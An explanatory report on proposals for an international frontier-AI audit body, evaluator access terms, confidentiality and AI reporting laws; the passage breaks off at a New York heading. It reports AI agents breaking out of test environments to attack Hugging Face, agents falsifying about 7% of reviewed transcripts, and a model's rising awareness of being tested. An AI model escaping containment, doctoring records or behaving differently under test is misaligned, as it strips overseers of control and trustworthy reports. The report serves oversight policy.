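# International institutions for auditing frontier AI: access, confidentiality and accountability

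## What would an international auditor of frontier AI do?

An international auditor of frontier AI would be an organisation, founded by several states, that checks whether the companies building the most capable AI models do what they claim and meet agreed safety standards. Its staff would examine evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as internal test results, security arrangements and records of accidents. As of December 2026, no such organisation exists. Governments, scientists and some of the companies have asked for one, or something similar, but they have rather different organisations in mind.

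### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A developer is a company or other organisation that trains frontier models. Because the most capable models change over time, an auditor needs a rule for deciding who falls under its authority. The usual suggestion is a threshold, either a level of capability or an amount of computing power.

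The host state is the state whose law governs the developer or the site that auditors want to see. For most frontier developers, that is the United States or China. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Much of an international auditor's staff would be foreign nationals in any one host state, so a similar directive could shut them out too.

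An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It overlaps with evaluation and inspection, and press reports often confuse the three. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Evaluators would test the model by setting it tasks and scoring its answers. Inspectors would visit or search a site, such as an office or a data centre. An auditor may use both methods, along with documents and interviews, and must then decide whether the claim is true. A developer could fail the audit even if its model passed every evaluation, for instance because it had submitted a weaker version for testing than the one its own staff use.

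Confidentiality is the duty of anyone who receives shared information to use it only for a stated purpose and to pass it on only under agreed rules. Secrecy is simpler, because the holder shares the information with nobody. A body's confidentiality regime is its set of rules for classifying, storing, sharing and releasing what it learns, and for punishing breaches.

The most useful definition of accountability here comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, an organisation that publishes an annual report and answers no questions about it is transparent to some degree but not accountable. The forum also has to know enough to ask good questions.

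An international auditor (the "audit body") would be both a forum and an actor in this relation. It would be a forum because developers would explain themselves to it. It would also be an actor that somebody would have to hold to account, because it would have great influence over an industry and access to that industry's secrets.

### The proposal from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), a short post by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made the comparison with nuclear inspection that still dominates the debate. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The founders proposed that an international authority should be able to inspect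 AI systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable, and suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of it and individual countries could follow.

The founders also thought the authority should deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country. Developers of models below the threshold should face neither licences nor audits. The founders wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems but conceded that they did not yet know how to design the mechanism.

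Quartz raised an early doubt about the nuclear model. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974, later expelled its inspectors, and left in 1994. In 2019, the agency's director general reported trouble keeping up with inspections as budgets shrank. For AI, the risk of a country leaving matters more than shrinking budgets, because most frontier developers are in two countries and an auditor would lose much of what it audits if either left.

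Campaigners returned to the idea in September 2025, when a group of AI experts asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no one should permit. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the group also wanted "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" for these prohibitions and an independent body to oversee them, but left the details to governments. It hoped for an agreement by the end of 2026.

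In May 2026 OpenAI supported a governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. The following month Altman told leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, that the world needed an "international forum" to establish accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Going by these reports, the company was asking for less than its founders had in 2023, since neither proposal mentions a power to inspect.

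Then came a run of incidents in which AI agents under test broke out of their test environments and reached other organisations' computers, among them those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. The original text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carried 22 names at its launch, from 20 states and the European Commission. The signatories want three things:

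1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks".
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
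3. UN member states should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request is cautiously worded, and some press accounts made it sound stronger. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the institution would "verify compliance", and in cash.ch's German-language report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, it would carry out the checks itself. But an institution that enables verification might only certify the national institutes or private firms that do the checking. The signatories did not specify which role they meant. They also did not use the word "audit", though A News reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. As Hindustan Times (2026) correctly reported, the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and names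 no thresholds.

More specific proposals followed within weeks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should negotiate a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He suggested the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems with strong hacking abilities. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, they asked for an international body that would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. The scientists regard voluntary commitments as insufficient. Six large AI companies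 had signed such commitments at the White House in September, with no formal means of enforcement.

On 9 November, President Macron of France convened governments, researchers and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, at a meeting that ended with the signing of a "Paris Call". According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut those systems down. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats in a common public repository, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)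 noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework with credible, independent oversight mechanisms at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados, according to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates. Guterres did not want a single model for all countries. He spoke of something more modest than a corps of inspectors, with comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from incidents, and help for countries to test AI in their own conditions.

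### Where governments stand

The United States has objected most plainly. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The panel assesses existing research and has no role in auditing companies, but the United States still demanded a recorded vote, which it lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the US representative invoked sovereignty, called the panel and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and urged the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said that these technologies would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. If the contents of a developer's records can shift the balance between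 states, defenders of an international audit body need to explain why those records should go to an organisation with staff from many states.

In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the objection at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) places China's ambassador on the opposite side. In February China had also associated itself with a joint statement for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, which asked for comprehensive international frameworks and a fair part for developing countries in shaping them. That statement concerns who should make the rules and doesn't show whether China would let foreigners read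 the records of Chinese developers. China did not sign the September appeal either. The United States and China do deal with each other directly, and they reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents the same month.

Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the list of September signatories, though absence did not always mean hostility. France had called the Security Council meeting and later hosted the Paris meeting. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchange on risk assessment and added that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. The US Treasury secretary also attended, even though Washington refuses global governance.

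The signatories are themselves divided. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the September appeal, but a few weeks later the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, goes further, objecting that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing law, including the laws against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison and their firms with fines in the billions. Spielkamp is right about how long a treaty takes, and national enforcement could well come first, but it would do less for countries that have no frontier developer in their jurisdiction and depend on what the host state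 chooses to tell them.

Some legislators from such countries have begun to organise. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a multi-party network, backs Singapore's convention. Its declaration, which had 58 signatures from 36 countries by 23 November, urges the General Assembly to pass a resolution opening negotiations. The signatories argue that countries without large AI companies are bringing AI into government services and critical infrastructure with no say over how developers build or release it.

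The General Assembly's next planned event is an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December. According to Biometric Update, the plenary is meant to build political support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting due in May 2027. It is still undecided whether one country would recognise an evaluation done in another, and whether an international body would have enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

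### Secrets and the four audiences

If states settled those questions and founded an audit body, it would have to read developers' most closely guarded information to be of any use. This would include methods that competitors would like to copy and descriptions of weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Host states would regard some of it as a matter of national security. Developers and states will share this information only with a body they trust to keep it confidential.

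Parliaments and publics, by contrast, need to know some of what the auditors found to judge the audit body. If they are told only that the auditors found nothing alarming, they cannot tell a thorough audit from a careless one, or from one in which the auditors had grown too friendly with the company. The remaining sections examine how much the audit body could disclose, and under what rules.

The 2026 proposals settle very little of this. The signatories of the Paris Call promise to publish "non-sensitive" results, but how much they publish will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive. If the developer decides, the public repository may contain mostly favourable results. The scientists want their registry of incidents to become public "eventually", which could mean once the developer has fixed the fault or only after public interest has faded. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal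 University comes somewhat closer to a rule in a November 2026 paper. He proposes that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and keep confidential any findings that would help an attacker, but he does not cover commercial or state secrets.

It helps to separate four audiences, because they need different things and pose different risks.

The audit body's auditors need the most detailed information, including raw test results and internal messages, and they can work under strict duties of confidentiality.

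Member governments would pay for the audit body and appoint its leadership, and the host state would often have to act on its findings. But these governments are also rivals. When Balakrishnan proposed the convention, he named countries' distrust of each other as an obstacle at a time of strategic competition over advanced technology. A full report sent to every member government would quickly reach several intelligence services.

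Legislatures approve government spending, question ministers and write the national laws that developers must obey. Parliamentarians for Global Action says legislators "must have a structured role in shaping and scrutinizing" any UN framework. But members of parliament have no seat in an international organisation and usually learn about its work from their own governments, which may have reasons to share little.

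The public includes journalists, independent researchers and the people who use the systems or are affected by them. Nobody can bind all these people to secrecy, and competitors and attackers also learn whatever the public learns.

An audit might find a flaw in a developer's test environment that could let a model reach the internet. The developer needs to know exactly what the flaw is, and the host state needs to know enough to order a repair. A legislator in Kenya needs to know whether her health ministry relies on that developer, how serious the flaw is, and whether anyone has dealt with it. The public has an interest in the same facts but doesn't need details that would help someone exploit the flaw. These needs are fairly compatible once the flaw is repaired, but much less so when a finding concerns the developer's general competence, a military customer, or the host state's conduct.

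## What do outside evaluators see today, and what may they publish?

Most outside evaluators of frontier AI still work remotely. A developer gives them an account, and they send the model tasks over the internet shortly before its release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators into their offices. An international audit body would ask for similar access, so the contracts for these visits are good evidence of what developers will show outsiders and what they will let outsiders disclose.

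### Five kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is permission to query a finished model. Evaluators can use the answers to establish what the model can do and whether its safeguards refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI has worked with outside testers since GPT-4, and its *strengthening safety with external testing* also describes outside reviews of its methods and testing by subject specialists. But evaluators can learn little from a finished model about what happened before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before its public release. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

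Evaluators with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can look inside the model as it works, or retrain it and see what changes. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the model from successive stages of training, which evaluators can compare to establish how a tendency developed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. During one phase of training, the rate at which o3 remarked that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A worrying tendency can also appear halfway through training and leave no visible trace in the finished model. Checkpoints are fairly easy to share, because evaluators can query them over the internet like any other model. Sharing weights is riskier, since anyone who steals them has the model and can try to remove its safety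 controls.

An evaluator who has a model's weights still can't tell how well the company guards the model in use. That requires access to internal infrastructure, such as the systems that monitor AI agents and the sandboxes (closed test environments) meant to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI models, tested Anthropic's monitoring directly and found a flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. Anthropic could have built a copy of those systems for outsiders to test remotely, but METR would have had trouble confirming that the copy matched the original.

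Staff know things that evaluators can't learn from the infrastructure or the manuals, such as which exceptions engineers make and where they think the gaps are. Evaluators who sit in on meetings can see how a company really decides to release a model or respond to an alarm. This access is hard to control. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves, move sensitive conversations elsewhere, or accidentally reveal secrets unrelated to the assessment.

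Documents record what a company knew at a given time, which its staff may have forgotten or prefer to forget. Incident logs show whether anyone acted on an alarm, and internal assessments show how the company arrived at a reassuring number. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic, but the monitoring did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended it. An evaluator who saw only the percentage would have had no reason to ask about those evaluations.

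Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, conclude that evaluators usually need access to infrastructure, staff and documents together, because they can use each source to find mistakes in the others.

### The first embedded assessments

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access to all three, usually while they work in the developer's offices. The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. METR did not report checking whether Anthropic's staff respond properly to the monitors' alarms.

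METR published its findings in a wider report on four developers, none of which could veto the text. But the published version lacks some of the supporting context, and METR did not mark each omission.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. They planned two days on site but spent six. They had to analyze about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. OpenAI supplied more transcripts on request, but the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified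 part of the record.

An international audit body would face the same difficulty after any large incident. Its staff could not read all the evidence themselves, and they would have to consider that the systems under investigation might have tampered with it.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published investigation, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood could still say what they had been unable to examine and how much the redactions mattered, so readers knew roughly how far to trust the conclusions.

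METR and Redwood had no such freedom in a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, each organisation sent one researcher. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed there. They found several new vulnerabilities, including weaknesses in monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

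Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a file name or an important finding. The company told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. Their two engagements took place at the same company in the same summer, and differed because of the terms they had managed to negotiate each time.

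### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more lasting arrangement, "unilaterally committing" the company to host an outside review team with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk-assessment staff. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

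OpenAI also accepted independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September agreement with the US government, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Associated Press reported that month that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. What "independent assessment" means depends largely on the contracts each company signs.

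On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements on his blog thezvi, thinks all four are good choices. Three will look mainly at alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, or at OpenAI's own tests of it. METR's work concerns reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

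| Assessor | Subject | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
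| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

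Apollo's terms cover redaction and employee testimony in unusual detail. Its team will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo gets relevant code and data, results from reinforcement learning, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The access covers only specific models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or for reasons of security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad.

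A similar rule applies to publication. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But an embarrassing finding about a safety system will usually involve confidential details too, so the rule will protect such findings only if somebody can test OpenAI's reasons for a redaction. Under Transluce's separate agreement, disputes about redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, and Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

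Apollo Research may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and may list the questions it could not answer. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, similarly proposes that evaluators state who they are, what they examined and how, what resources they could use, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. This information doesn't replace missing evidence, but it helps readers tell whether evaluators looked for a problem and found nothing or were unable to look.

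The terms on employee testimony are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records itself or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer said.

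This rule makes some sense, since an employee may be mistaken and a second source strengthens any finding. But the records that would confirm the engineer's remark may fall outside the agreed models and periods. A request for attestation also alerts OpenAI that somebody has talked, and because OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, managers might well guess who it was. If an unlisted employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer would need some courage to raise a serious worry this way. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Other employees may take the dismissals as a warning, whether or not they were justified.

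### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics objected to the agreements as soon as OpenAI announced them. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complains that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which may be the most important criticism for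 anyone interested in audits.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and a procedure lets them get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use.

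"Employee-like" is a poor description of the terms of Transluce's access to OpenAI, because employees do not normally need their employer's permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Still, Transluce will see raw records of models' reasoning, OpenAI's internal alignment tests and at least one model that the company uses only internally, none of which outside evaluators could normally see before. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

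The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce may examine such a model but may not publish results about it, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on internal models. The public will therefore learn least about the models that have caused the most alarm so far. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and the two sides plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

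In early December the dispute extended to Apollo's own pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had gone public while talks were continuing.

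Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot yet settle who is right. The disagreement may be partly about timing, because Apollo's work has two stages and Chen was speaking of initial access. But if Apollo is never given access beyond one training phase, it cannot test all four of its claims. Its staff need records of internal use to judge whether models have attempted subversion during that use. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) repeats this concern.

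### Better terms

The recommendations Charnock and colleagues published in September 2026 offer a standard for judging the November agreements. They call for evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also say a developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. Such a rule would make Apollo's dispute much easier to follow, since there would be a list of requests and reasons. Transluce has something close to this. It may publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined, although OpenAI doesn't have to justify its decisions.

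They also want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a developer may change its models, monitoring and permissions soon after the evaluators leave. In their pilot, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. But evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to identify with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators where there are enough of them, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

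Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact a narrow class of sensitive information, while evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether each redaction affects the conclusions. Apollo's terms are fairly close to this. Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer stop publication altogether. They acknowledge that such clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would learn little more than that an assessment had happened.

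They propose that a named senior employee first answer for the company's response to serious findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would then have to go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts, with a timetable, and its reasons for rejecting the others.

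Developers' main worry, according to Reuters, is that evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. The concern is reasonable because evaluators who work in a developer's office will overhear things. Charnock and colleagues propose company-owned devices, logs of what evaluators open, limits on what they may take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They add that an evaluator under these restrictions could in some respects be a smaller risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

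Even with better terms, the public would need a way to compare audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) suggests one, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. It runs from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The assessments of 2026 are much nearer the bottom, since they were short or narrow and relied heavily on what the company chose to provide. An international audit body would need to work nearer the top, because a government that suspects a rival state's developer of cheating would get little reassurance from an audit that assumes the developer is honest.

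### What a contract cannot supply

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and it cannot guarantee secrecy because a court may order disclosure. After a data breach at the US bank Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over a security consultant's forensic report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should warn the developer of any legal demand for disclosure and ask the court to keep the material confidential, though the court may refuse.

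A contract also cannot give evaluators a lasting right of access without the developer's consent. When Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo can say publicly that its access is too narrow, which puts pressure on the company while journalists are interested, but an evaluator that complains too often may not be invited back. A firmer contract would help until it expired. The developer could then decline to renew it, and would have the most reason to do so when it had something to hide.

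In the US, no company may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so a company that shuts the inspector out must stop production. No agreement between an AI developer and a nonprofit has that effect. Legislators can create stronger duties, as Illinois has begun to do by requiring annual independent audits. An international audit body would need a treaty or the host state's law to give it a right of entry.

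Evaluators under these contracts also have no general duty to tell a public authority what they find. METR's account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure to follow if the company refuses to fix a serious flaw. Transluce can take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body in a largely unredacted report. They concede that this may be difficult while assessments are voluntary, since developers may refuse access to people who could report them. They therefore ask that contracts at least preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights. Where neither the contract nor the law requires a report, a government may learn of a serious danger only if the company discloses it or an individual evaluator risks speaking up.

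## What do AI laws and government testers keep secret today?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report to public officials. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules since August. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test models, though developers take part voluntarily. These regimes differ in what developers must hand over, who reads it, what the public gets, and what elected legislators may see.

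### The European Union

The European Commission has the widest powers. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents and further information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It can request access to the source code and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which draws on reporting by Politico. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

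The unit that would use these powers has 37 officials. Its head, Matthieu Delescluse, said early in 2026 that it was already talking to most developers of the most advanced models and could make formal requests if necessary. Informal talks are quicker, but they make it harder for outsiders to learn what the Commission asked for and what it got. The Commission also withholds the names of most of the unit's staff, citing its usual practice for junior officials, so outsiders can't easily check them for conflicts of interest. Of the few whose names are known, one came from Google and another, who has since left, had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor.

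Much of what the unit reads will probably come through the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models, covering the model's risks, the evaluations used to assess them, and the safeguards. The Commission gets the report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the developer require them. The United States could therefore use its own law to keep parts of a report from European officials. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

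*Article 78* is the main secrecy rule in the European Union's AI Act. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that authorities will cooperate better if they trust each other with information. The recital also lists the effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect, so secrecy isn't meant to stop officials from doing their work. An analysis published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 nevertheless favours trade secrecy in practice, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms.

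Anyone in the EU can request documents from the Commission under a 2001 regulation on public access. But the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A model report could easily fall under both exceptions. Members of the European Parliament can make the same requests and put written questions to the Commission, which decides how much to include in a public answer.

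### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the state laws, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

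Developers send other reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and much sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Journalists cannot obtain any of these reports under the state's public-records law. Legislators said they exempted the reports because disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

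The office may not receive many incident reports, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get round its controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could make a decent case that the attack was not a critical safety incident.

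Under the law, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send the legislature incident reports and reports from employees who warn of serious dangers, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The clause does not mention the summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. Legislators may therefore receive a report of an accident without any stated way to get the assessments that could have warned of it.

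From January 2027, legislators will also receive anonymised, aggregated annual reports on incidents and employees' warnings. Anonymity works poorly with so few large companies. If only one incident were reported all year, almost any useful description would identify the developer, so the office might disclose very little.

Federal rules could further reduce the information California receives. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule, even one that does not require them to report incidents to California. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which matters for companies that supply the military.

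An earlier draft of SB 53, reproduced by CalMatters (*SB 53*, 2025), would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Auditors would have sent the Attorney General a short summary of their findings, and the public could not have requested that summary. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

### New York

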